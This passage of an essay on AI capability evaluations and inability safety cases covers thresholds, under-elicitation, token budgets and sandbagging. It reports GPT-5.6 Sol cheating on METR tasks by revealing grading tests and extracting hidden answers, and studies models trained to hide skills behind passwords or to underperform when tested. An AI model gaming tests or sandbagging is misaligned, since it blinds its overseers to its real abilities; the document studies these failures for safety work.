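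A large margin can set the threshold too low. New scaffolding multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting buffer overflows by about 14. To allow for a gain of that size, the developer would have to set the threshold at 18 / 14, or about 1.3 puzzles. Novices solve 5 puzzles with a search engine, so the developer would treat a model as dangerous even if it solved fewer than they did. In this example, any margin larger than a factor of 18 / 5 = 3.6 puts the threshold below the novices' score.

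A developer can still choose a low threshold if it accepts that it will often add safeguards to models that do not need them. Anthropic does this for known types of weapon. It says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1, and it has conservatively treated several models as if they had reached it.

A low threshold gives no further information once models pass it, so the developer must then raise it after seeing the results or decide in some other way. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company had been right to release that model but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer on Opus 5.

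### Numbers or words

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to how developers use thresholds in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay, but the three write on their own behalf. They examined the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by early 2025.

They mainly object that several frameworks treat a model's measured performance as its actual ability. They illustrate this by adding the missing words to the companies' sentences, so that DeepMind's measures for models "reaching" a dangerous level become measures for models "assessed as" reaching it. Because tests can miss abilities, some models that have crossed a threshold will score below it. They found that none of the frameworks adequately allowed for these false negatives.

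They add that OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate a false alarm and overrule its own test, but gave it no way to discover that a test had missed something. Under such a rule, a company tends to correct errors that make a model look dangerous but not those that make it look safe.

Collman and colleagues also doubt that a harm always has a single minimum set of required abilities, as DeepMind's framework assumed. In their example, deep practical knowledge of biology, an exceptional ability to learn new skills, or very good long-term planning might each be enough to enable the development of an engineered pathogen. A model could then be below the threshold for biological knowledge but still be dangerous because of one of the other abilities.

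They want developers to estimate how often their tests raise false alarms and how often they miss real dangers, to say what trade-off between the two they will accept, and to state how much risk remains. With invented figures, suppose that 10% of models like the one under test are dangerous:

| Threshold | Dangerous models that score below it | Harmless models that score above it | Chance that a model below it is dangerous |
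|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30% | 5% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 10% | 40% | 1.8% |

The last column is calculated from the others. At a threshold of 18, for example, it is (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95). Lowering the threshold roughly halves the remaining risk, but the developer then treats 40% of harmless models as dangerous. Readers can't see this tradeoff if the developer publishes only the threshold.

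The example gives some support to Goemans and colleagues' decision to keep their top-level risk threshold qualitative. If poor elicitation meant that 60% of dangerous models scored below 18, instead of 30%, the chance in the first row would rise from 3.4% to 6.6%, and a developer has little evidence for choosing between 30% and 60%. Goemans and colleagues admit that a qualitative threshold leaves "significant room for interpretation" but consider it the most honest option for now.

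Collman and colleagues would answer that a guess is still worth publishing because other people can see and criticise it. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. But NASA has long experience with rockets, while a developer has no record of dangerous models that a test failed to detect.

The two positions can be reconciled, because a developer could describe unacceptable harm in words and still estimate how often its tests would miss a dangerous model. Goemans and colleagues themselves suggest further research on assigning a probability to each claim in a safety case.

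Anthropic has moved further from thresholds fixed in advance. In its 2026 policy, it says AI is developing too fast for it to specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. This avoids arbitrary scores, but it gives up the protection of agreeing on a threshold before seeing the results. Anthropic acknowledges that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether a developer's argument is adequate.

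## Did the testers get the model's best performance?

The developer compares a measured score with its threshold, and that score can be too low for ordinary reasons. The prompt may leave out information the model needs. The model may refuse, or a tool may crash. Testers may try each puzzle once when an attacker would try it fifty times, or stop the model at a spending limit that an attacker would raise.

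Goemans and colleagues call this prosaic under-elicitation, to distinguish it from deliberate underperformance by the model. They define it as elicitation that falls short of what the attacker in the threat model could foreseeably achieve. By that standard, which Barnett and Thiergart also accept for misuse, testers only have to get as much out of the model as the attacker could. In the water-plant example, the argument fails if the attacker could get the model to solve 18 puzzles when the testers got it to solve 9.

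### The template's standard, step by step

Goemans and colleagues take part of their procedure from guidelines by METR. Put together, the steps are:

1. Decide how much effort the threat model calls for. The template's technical non-expert has little money or time, so limited elicitation may be enough. A well-resourced state may spend $10 million to $1 billion on an operation. The most demanding standard is state-of-the-art elicitation, which uses the best methods known at the time.
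2. Set aside some tasks as a development set. Testers can adapt their prompts and tools to these tasks as much as they like, and keep the remaining tasks, the test set, for the measurement.
3. Run the model on the development set and find out why it fails. METR (2024) separates spurious failures, which are easy to fix, from real ones.
4. Improve the prompts, scaffolding and training, and repeat until no spurious failures remain and further work brings little gain. Ideally, testers should not stop while any known approach would predictably bring a large improvement.
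5. Run the test set, with a token budget and a number of runs that METR would fit to each task. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.) Testers should still correct spurious failures at this point, by counting the run as a success, patching the failure by hand, or fixing the cause and running the task again. They should leave real failures alone.
6. Document the process and give the report, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent reviewers.

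It would be a spurious failure if the invented model had the hidden string on its screen but ran out of turns before submitting it. A real failure would be if it still misunderstood how an industrial controller checks passwords after the testers had tried to fix this on the development set.

Goemans and colleagues also accept indirect evidence, such as adherence to METR's guidelines or an audit of the company's quality management. This evidence is weaker because a well-run team can still write a bad prompt.

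METR hopes that a small, experienced team could complete its protocol within a month, but warns that correcting failures at test time may take a lot of labour. OpenAI allowed less time for gpt-oss, considering only those recommendations from outside reviewers that it could carry out within 14 business days.

### When a second team got more from the same test

Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, produced the GPT-4 Turbo result on exploiting buffer overflows that Barnett and Thiergart cite. It used CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that Meta had built earlier in 2024. Meta had concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

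Glazunov and Brand (2024), the Project Zero researchers, thought Meta had made the test unrealistically hard. The model received a program's whole source file and had to reply with a single input string, without writing out any reasoning. When they repeated this setup, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% on one attempt and 20% over 20 attempts. They then gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger, an automatic check on its answers and up to 16 steps, and it scored 71% on one attempt and 100% over ten.

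More attempts with Meta's prompt would not have revealed this ability. Every success in those runs was a partial solution worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 50%. A tester who varied only the number of attempts would have seen diminishing returns and stopped. Step 4 is therefore only as good as the range of changes testers try before deciding that returns have diminished.

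Leaving one sentence out of a prompt can greatly lower a model's score. Meta's prompt did not mention that the model had to exploit a memory flaw, and at first Glazunov and Brand left this out too. When they added a sentence saying so, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 26% to as much as 72% over 20 attempts.

Re-tests can also exaggerate improvement. On Meta's harder memory-corruption tests, Glazunov and Brand reported an improvement from 24% to 76%, but the 24% came from a different model. GPT-4 Turbo, which scored the 76%, had originally scored 16%. Better crash detection doubled that to 32% before the model had any new tools. They then noticed that many of the test programs contained an accidental shortcut that made them easy to crash. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 76% to 55%.

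The other well-known case concerns InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at secondary-school level. In March 2024 Mary Phuong's team at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81. In December Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reported solving 81 of 85 with OpenAI's models. That comparison mixes newer models with better elicitation, but their paper also contains a cleaner one, which uses GPT-4o throughout:

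| Setup for GPT-4o | Puzzles solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Original setup: 10 actions, tool output cut to 500 characters, one attempt | 26 |
| Original setup, ten attempts | 43 |
| 30 turns, more tools, a planning step, reasoning before each action, five attempts | 79 |

Some of the failures in the original setup were spurious in METR's sense, because agents often found the hidden string but could not submit it in time. Turtayev and colleagues also changed one feature of their best setup at a time. Each change reduced the number of puzzles solved by 2 to 10, with the largest drop coming from a switch to a smaller model, so no single omission explains the low starting score.

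They also suspected that the models had seen some answers in training, because an agent sometimes guessed strings from unrelated puzzles. They told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, and it got 9 right. Even without those 9 puzzles, GPT-4o in the best setup solved at least 70 of the other 76. But the experiment did not settle their doubts, so the model may still have recalled some of its 79 answers from training.

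Both teams mostly used techniques that were already known, so the first testers could have found these abilities at the time. These are therefore cases of prosaic under-elicitation rather than of techniques invented later.

### How many failed attempts are enough

Language models do not give the same answer every time, so a model that fails a puzzle once may solve it on the next attempt. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that n failures cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

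p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance that testers see no success if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | 10% | 55% |
| 149 | 2% | 5% |

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once. Testers who made 30 attempts would more likely than not have seen no successes.

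The number of attempts an attacker can afford is easy to estimate for cyberattacks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports an average cost of about $10 for a long attempt. The template's non-expert has $1,000, which buys about 100 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the expected cost of one success is about $500, half that budget.

To be 95% confident that this attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding in 100 attempts, the developer would need to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%. That would take about 5,840 attempts without a success, or $58,000 at the same price. Doing this for each of the 40 water-plant puzzles would cost $2.3 million. In general, testers need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, so repetition alone is an expensive way to show inability. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing the model on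 easier versions of the task. This gives more information for the money, because a model that always fails the easier versions is unlikely to have an undetected 2% chance of success on the hard ones.

Repeated attempts can also raise the total score. Suppose the invented model would solve 10 of its 31 failed puzzles on 5% of attempts. Testers who tried each of the 10 once would expect 0.5 successes on average. An attacker who tried each 50 times would expect to solve about 9, which would raise the total to 18, the developer's threshold.

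These calculations overstate the danger when attempts are slow or visible. A failed attack on a live water plant may alert its staff or lock an account, making later attempts much harder, though an attacker who has a copy of the plant's software can practise on it without that risk. In biology, each attempt may take weeks in the laboratory. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, accounts for this by asking testers to allow many attempts when the threat model makes that relevant, as it does for coding.

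The attacker also has to recognise a success. Someone breaking into a computer knows immediately whether the attempt worked, but someone who gets 100 different answers to a laboratory question may not know which is right. Testers who count a task as solved if any answer was correct are assuming that the attacker can identify the correct one.

### How large the budget should be

Testers also limit the length of each attempt, usually by capping tokens, turns, time or money. AISI says that these limits rarely mattered until late 2025, because most models lost track of long tasks and soon stopped making progress. It then tested newer models on its private hacking tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt, while the security company Irregular ran similar tests with up to 1,000 turns. Recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only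 when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling. A developer who tested only at 2 million tokens would report that the model almost always fails.

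AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that it could not fully separate the effects of the scaffolding and the model. Its later *More compute, more capability* measured how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, for models to still complete it 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the strongest models. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

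The effect varies by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026, running each model five times per task in each of two conditions.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
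|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software results can be reconciled with AISI's statement that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25%, if most of that gain comes before about 7 million tokens. The most generous published evaluations already allow that many. A developer who used under 1 million tokens, the lower end of the published range, would still miss the gain.

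McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's hacking tasks, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The models got automatic feedback on whether they had succeeded. Such feedback seems fair for hacking, for the reason already given, but it would overstate a model's ability in most other fields.

They propose a measure that would make the template's phrase "diminishing returns" more exact. If y is the score and the cap is the largest budget tested, the remaining growth is

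g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

in percentage points for each tenfold increase in budget. They call growth weak when g is below 1. If the invented model solves 8 of 40 puzzles at 25 million tokens and 9 at 50 million, then g = (22.5 − 20) / 0.301, or about 8, and the developer has not found the plateau. With so few puzzles, though, one lucky success could produce the whole slope, so the testers would have to repeat the runs before drawing any conclusion.

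Newer models generally gain more from a large token budget than older ones, which weakens the practice of using an earlier model as the threshold. Two models might score about the same when testers stop both at 2 million tokens, while the newer one would score much higher at 50 million.

Other studies found little benefit from extra spending. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely improved one anonymous model's performance on Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. In *CTFExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved between 55% and 62.5% of web-hacking targets whatever its budget and number of agents, and Claude Opus 4.5 often reached dead ends when it could launch more agents. But in *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), the same Opus model's score rose from 11.0% to 19.2% when the spending limit was raised from $5 to $10 a task. How the scaffolding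 uses the budget seems to matter as much as the amount.

The null results are good news for developers in one respect, because they show that a developer can sometimes find and publish a flat curve. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) repeated 21 runs that its software had stopped when the agents used up a budget of 5 million tokens, this time without the cut-off. Some agents improved substantially, but many weak results remained. Evidence like this answers the doubt about budgets for that scaffolding. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat curve may still come from how the test was run, as the repeated runs of Meta's prompt showed.

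Testers also choose how much a model reasons before it acts. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 percentage points between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, nearly all of it between medium and high, while GPT-5.4 changed by less than 4 points. A developer who tested only at the default setting could not have known whether a different setting would change its model's results this much.

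### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers sometimes get plenty of effort out of a model and still cannot say what it can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time.

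GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffolding. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs:

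| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the first figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

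If a developer had set a threshold of 50 hours, the model would have stayed below it under METR's standard method, even at the top of the confidence interval, but exceeded it under either of the other methods. The standard method suits comparisons of honest problem-solving between models, but in an inability argument it errs in the dangerous direction because it can understate what a model is able to do. A model that cheated on a 20-hour task might also have been able to do the work properly, yet the method counts the run as a failure. Discarding such runs avoids assuming that the model couldn't do the task, but it left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

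For a cyber threat model, the cheating is evidence of ability, because finding a flaw in a test system and using it to extract hidden files is close to what an attacker does. A developer who marked those runs as failures would discard some of its most relevant evidence.

The case also casts doubt on an assumption in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues assume, without offering evidence, that a score can be too low for only two important reasons, prosaic under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance. GPT-5.6 Sol fits neither well, because its testers were not careless and the model was trying to score highly.

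METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it is no longer an inability argument based on METR's own test, and a trend is poor protection against a model that departs from it.

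A better answer would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, much as METR's 2024 guidelines recommend for spurious failures. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so testers could try changing that too. Both fixes take time and may need several rounds, since a model that found one loophole can look for another.

### Which doubts the remedies remove

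Reviewing transcripts is the best way to catch broken tools, missing turns and cheating, because all of these leave traces. Independent reviewers can do this without running the model, but they cannot see an ability that no run brought out. A reviewer of Meta's original tests would have found one wrong answer and no reasoning in each transcript.

Testing a version of the model that does not refuse is a more complete solution to refusals. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that outside evaluators get at least a "helpful-only" model, one that its developer has not trained to refuse, with no extra filters on its answers. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. Such access rules out refusals as the cause of a low score, and reviewers can confirm this by counting the refusals that remain. A poor prompt or a small budget can still lower the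 score.

Doubts about attempts and budgets are the easiest to answer in principle, since a developer can publish how many runs it made, the limits on each, and how scores change as the budget rises. AISI has started to test models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more computing power no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. It is also looking for ways to predict high-budget results from low-budget runs, which would make repeated testing less expensive. For the template's non-expert, with $1,000 and public tools, a developer can plausibly match everything the attacker could do at the time of the test. It cannot claim the same for a state that spends $10 million or more and keeps its methods secret. Matching today's attacker also doesn't account for scaffolding and fine-tuning that people develop later.

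AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* and the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, both published in July 2025, are attempts to make elicitation more rigorous. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement was to begin a year later.

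The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's requirements with the practices of eight developers. Companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation. The methods must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way the company expects people to use the model. The code's examples include adjusting computing power at test time, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

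This is close to the template's standard, with the advantage that a regulator can ask about it. It would probably have caught the first tests on CyberSecEval 2 and InterCode-CTF, since better methods were already available. But a phrase like "state-of-the-art" doesn't specify how many attempts or tokens to allow. In developers' reports, the institute found practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts per question in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Five attempts are much better than one, but five failures on a question are still consistent with a 45% success rate.

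The code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, who could catch a developer's careless elicitation. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, so a developer that failed to get its model's best performance could use the low score to avoid the outside evaluators, who are most likely to notice the failure.

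## Could the model have underperformed on purpose?

Better prompts and larger budgets bring a model's score closer to its real ability only if the model is trying to do well. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Goemans and colleagues define it as underperformance for a strategic purpose, such as avoiding shutdown.

Suppose the model in the water-plant example could solve 25 of the 40 hacking puzzles, but it recognises the test and can tell that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, so it solves only 9. Reviewers who read the transcripts find ordinary-looking mistakes and no broken tools.

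Repeating the test does not show whether a model is failing on purpose. By the earlier calculation, 149 failures in a row rule out a success rate of 2%, but only if the model tries every time. A model that fails on purpose could fail 10,000 times in a row, so we could not infer its ability from the number of failures.

Evaluation awareness means a model recognises a test and acts differently because of it. It can occur without sandbagging, since a model that recognises a test might try harder. A model can also hide a skill without recognising tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that developers could cause this by accident. Training meant to remove dangerous knowledge might only hide it, and training a model not to refuse might replace open refusals with poor answers. A malicious developer could also train a model to hide skills in order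 to mislead auditors.

Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse. That is reasonable if the model underperforms for everyone, because an attacker then gets the same poor help as the testers, at least until the attacker fine-tunes the model. If the model underperforms only when it recognises a test, the attacker gets its full ability, and the developer's low score is not evidence that the model is unable to help.

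### The template's answer

The cyber template uses supervised fine-tuning to check for sandbagging. Testers train the model on correct solutions to some of the tasks, then test it on new tasks. The training changes the model's weights so that correct solutions become more likely, whatever the model would otherwise have written, whereas a prompt leaves the model able to answer badly on purpose.

A few examples should be enough for a model to show a skill it already has, but they are not enough to teach it a new one. Its score on new tasks should therefore jump if it has the skill and improve slowly if it doesn't.

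Goemans and colleagues also argue that a scheming model could not get past fine-tuning without a sudden and significant increase in capabilities, and they list such an increase as a defeater. They suggest using the trend across a family of models as evidence against it, since an abrupt leap is less likely if performance has risen smoothly with model size and computing power.

The trend can be drawn from test scores, but those could themselves be too low because of sandbagging. It can also be drawn from how well a model predicts text during its initial training, which is harder to distort but gives little information about a particular skill such as hacking.

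The template also acknowledges that fine-tuning could fail without any leap in ability, for either of two reasons:

- The demonstrations may suit the model badly. It may be unable to learn the testers' method but able to succeed by another method that they did not think of.
- The training may not take hold, or may improve the model only on tasks like the examples.

Goemans and colleagues do not develop an answer to either problem.

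### Models built to hide a skill

Researchers can test the fine-tuning check by training a model to hide a skill and then trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned each model without using the password and measured how much of the ability it showed with the password came back.

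The experiments used open models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The main tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

| What the testers had | How much hidden ability they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of tasks with long answers | Often most of it, from a single example |
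| Good demonstrations of multiple-choice questions | Most of it, but only after a few hundred examples |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model, with many errors | Only part of it, however many examples they used |
| Good demonstrations from one of several locked subjects | Usually as much as with examples from all of them |
| Good demonstrations from a subject that was not locked | Little |
| No demonstrations, but a way to mark answers | Most of it for code and code explanations, much less for mathematics when the model's starting level was very low |

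The results confirm that poor demonstrations are a serious problem. Greenblatt and colleagues apply the finding to Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If Claude 3 had been hiding skills beyond the earlier model's, that training might have recovered only some of them. The same problem would affect any model whose hidden ability exceeded that of the best available human demonstrators.

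The mathematics result shows a related limit. Testers without demonstrations can reward the model for correct answers, but this works only if the model gives correct answers often enough for training to reinforce them.

The other worry in the template, that training might not generalise, looks less serious given these results. Examples from one area of mathematics unlocked the rest, and examples from one subject could unlock another even when the two had different passwords. But the final outcome depended on using examples from the locked subjects, and testers who do not know what a model is hiding cannot be sure they have done so.

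### An audit of five models

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a harder test in which the auditors did not know which models had a hidden skill. One team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password or similar trigger. The other three had no hidden ability, although two had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

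The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, using up to 16 correct demonstrations for a test. They reported how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was hiding | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
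|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Ability on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Ability on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Nothing | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Nothing | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the auditors had to give it an estimate of at least 90% if it was sandbagging and at most 50% if it was harmless. By this standard, they got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they reported being confident that only Cedar should be deployed, although Cedar was hiding the most. Later, a single correct demonstration raised Cedar's score so much that they changed their minds.

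The result for Oak matters most for the cyber template. Oak underperformed only on InterCode-CTF, the school-level hacking puzzles discussed earlier. The auditors became suspicious when different prompts raised its score by 8 percentage points, but they ran out of time to train it on the puzzles. Taylor and colleagues later found that a single correct demonstration would have restored its full performance, while training it on other kinds of task, or training it not to refuse, did not work.

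A developer who follows the template would therefore need to fine-tune the model on every kind of task in the safety case. For example, success on puzzles about finding vulnerabilities would not show whether the model was holding back on exploiting them.

Training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so it was hard to tell which models were sandbagging. This is less of a problem for an inability argument, because a developer can compare the higher score with the threshold without deciding whether the model was hiding its ability. The drawback is that some harmless models will appear more dangerous than they were before training. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now to remove any sandbagging, and say that reliable ways to detect it need more research.

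### What a built model can show about others

If a method fails on a model built to underperform, at least one model can defeat it. Success is harder to interpret, because the model may have been an easy case. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises this concern about earlier password-locked models, whose skills were easily recovered by prompting and further training. The paper describes a way of building models that better resist both techniques.

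Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why hidden skills may be easier to recover from their models than from real ones. A simple password rule may be much easier to undo than whatever makes a real model hold back. They had also trained each model to be especially good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to recover. In a small experiment with models that had the password rule from the start of training, testers needed two to four times as many examples to recover the skill.

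Real sandbagging could be easier or harder to deal with than the versions in the audit. A model that reasoned about its plan in writing might reveal it, which Cedar and Oak could not do because their underperformance was a trained habit. But a model with a plan might also resist elicitation in ways that Cedar and Oak could not.

The sample was also small. Training on correct demonstrations worked on both sandbagging models in the final game. Two successes out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that fails on 78% of such models, by the formula used earlier for repeated attempts. Both models also came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues therefore offer no statistical guarantee.

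The fine-tuning check is still much better than nothing. If a developer fine-tunes the model on good demonstrations of each type of task and the score stays low, the developer has ruled out the simplest kinds of hidden ability. The evidence is weaker for more open-ended tasks, because a tester may not be able to write a correct demonstration of, for example, a long attack on an industrial network.

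### Does DeepMind's case assume what it sets out to prove?

Google DeepMind's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro is more vulnerable to this doubt than the cyber template, because it concerns a model that might act against its developer's wishes. DeepMind listed sandbagging and evaluation awareness among the reasons its results might understate the model's ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that DeepMind then treated the results as reliable without arguing that the model was not sandbagging, using any technique to reduce that risk, or estimating how much the conclusion would change if the model was sandbagging.

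They go further and argue that the case assumes the model lacks the capability, which is what the case is meant to show. A model with even modest strategic awareness, they say, would have both the means and the incentive to do badly on a test of that awareness.

Deliberate sandbagging requires some situational awareness, since the model has to recognise the test and see a reason to fail it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures are therefore genuine if it lacks this awareness, but they might be deliberate if it has it. DeepMind can trust the failures if it already knows that the model lacks situational awareness, which is what the failures are supposed to establish.

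According to the reviewers, DeepMind gave no reason for trusting the tests, so the more exact objection is that the argument has an unsupported premise. DeepMind cannot support that premise with the model's lack of awareness, because that is the conclusion and the argument would then be circular.

The size of the problem depends on how likely an aware model would be to hide its awareness. Earlier, an invented model failed a narrow awareness test 95% of the time if it lacked the behaviour and 30% of the time if it had it. Suppose that a model with the behaviour sometimes also fails on purpose. The weight of a failure as evidence of inability, on the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure, then changes as follows:

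| Chance that an aware model fails on purpose | Chance that it fails for any reason | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 100% | −0.03 |

In the last row, a failure is very slightly better evidence that the model was aware than that it was not. DeepMind could defend the first or second row by arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro has no motive to deceive. But DeepMind's main claim is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", so the argument cannot rely on good motives. If it did, it would become partly a trustworthiness argument.

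A better reply for DeepMind is that sandbagging on an awareness test probably takes more awareness than passing it. In DeepMind's typical task, the model only has to notice that a setting is blocking its work and change that setting. To sandbag, it also has to recognise the test, work out what a high score would lead to, and fail convincingly. A model with moderate awareness should therefore pass, and only a model with much more could hide its awareness.

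If awareness grows gradually from one model to the next, DeepMind should see models that pass its awareness tests before it sees any that can pretend to fail them. Earlier models' honest progress would then support the premise without assuming the conclusion. This is the template's argument from smooth trends, and it has the same defeater. The argument also requires frequent tests and assumes that models acquire the easier forms of awareness first, which is as doubtful here as it was for hacking skills.

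The either-or structure of DeepMind's argument gives no extra protection against sandbagging, because a model aware enough to sandbag could hide both its stealth abilities and its awareness.

Fine-tuning would give an independent check for deliberate underperformance, but it is poorly suited to the awareness tasks. Most of them have the same solution, which the model might learn from one correct demonstration, so a higher score afterwards would not show that it had noticed the obstacle before. A score that stayed low would be more informative. The check would work better on the stealth tasks, because knowing to cover one's tracks is not enough to do it well.

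### What the model did and what it knew

The reviewers add that DeepMind's awareness tests record only actions, so they cannot distinguish a model that did not realise it could change the configuration file from one that realised this and chose not to. Only the first case supports the claim that the model could not change the file.

DeepMind could answer that a model's private understanding does not matter because an inability argument concerns what the model can do. That answer works only if the model lacks the skill to remove the obstacle it understands. A model that has the skill but declines to use it could decide differently after deployment.

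The reviewers note that DeepMind neither examined the model's internal state nor used techniques meant to bring out hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues' audit gives some idea of what an examination might have achieved. The auditors used linear probes, which are simple statistical tests for patterns of internal activity associated with deception. The probes correctly signalled deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, better than the auditors did by reading transcripts. But they also raised false alarms about harmless models with odd habits, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

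A probe would be useful supporting evidence in a case like DeepMind's, but the case would then also depend on the claim that the pattern the probe detects corresponds to deception in the particular model being evaluated.

### How the 2024 judgement has aged

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and judged that the frontier models of the day were "very unlikely to be capable of such deceptive behaviour". They added that some researchers expected sandbagging to become plausible as AI systems became better at pursuing goals.

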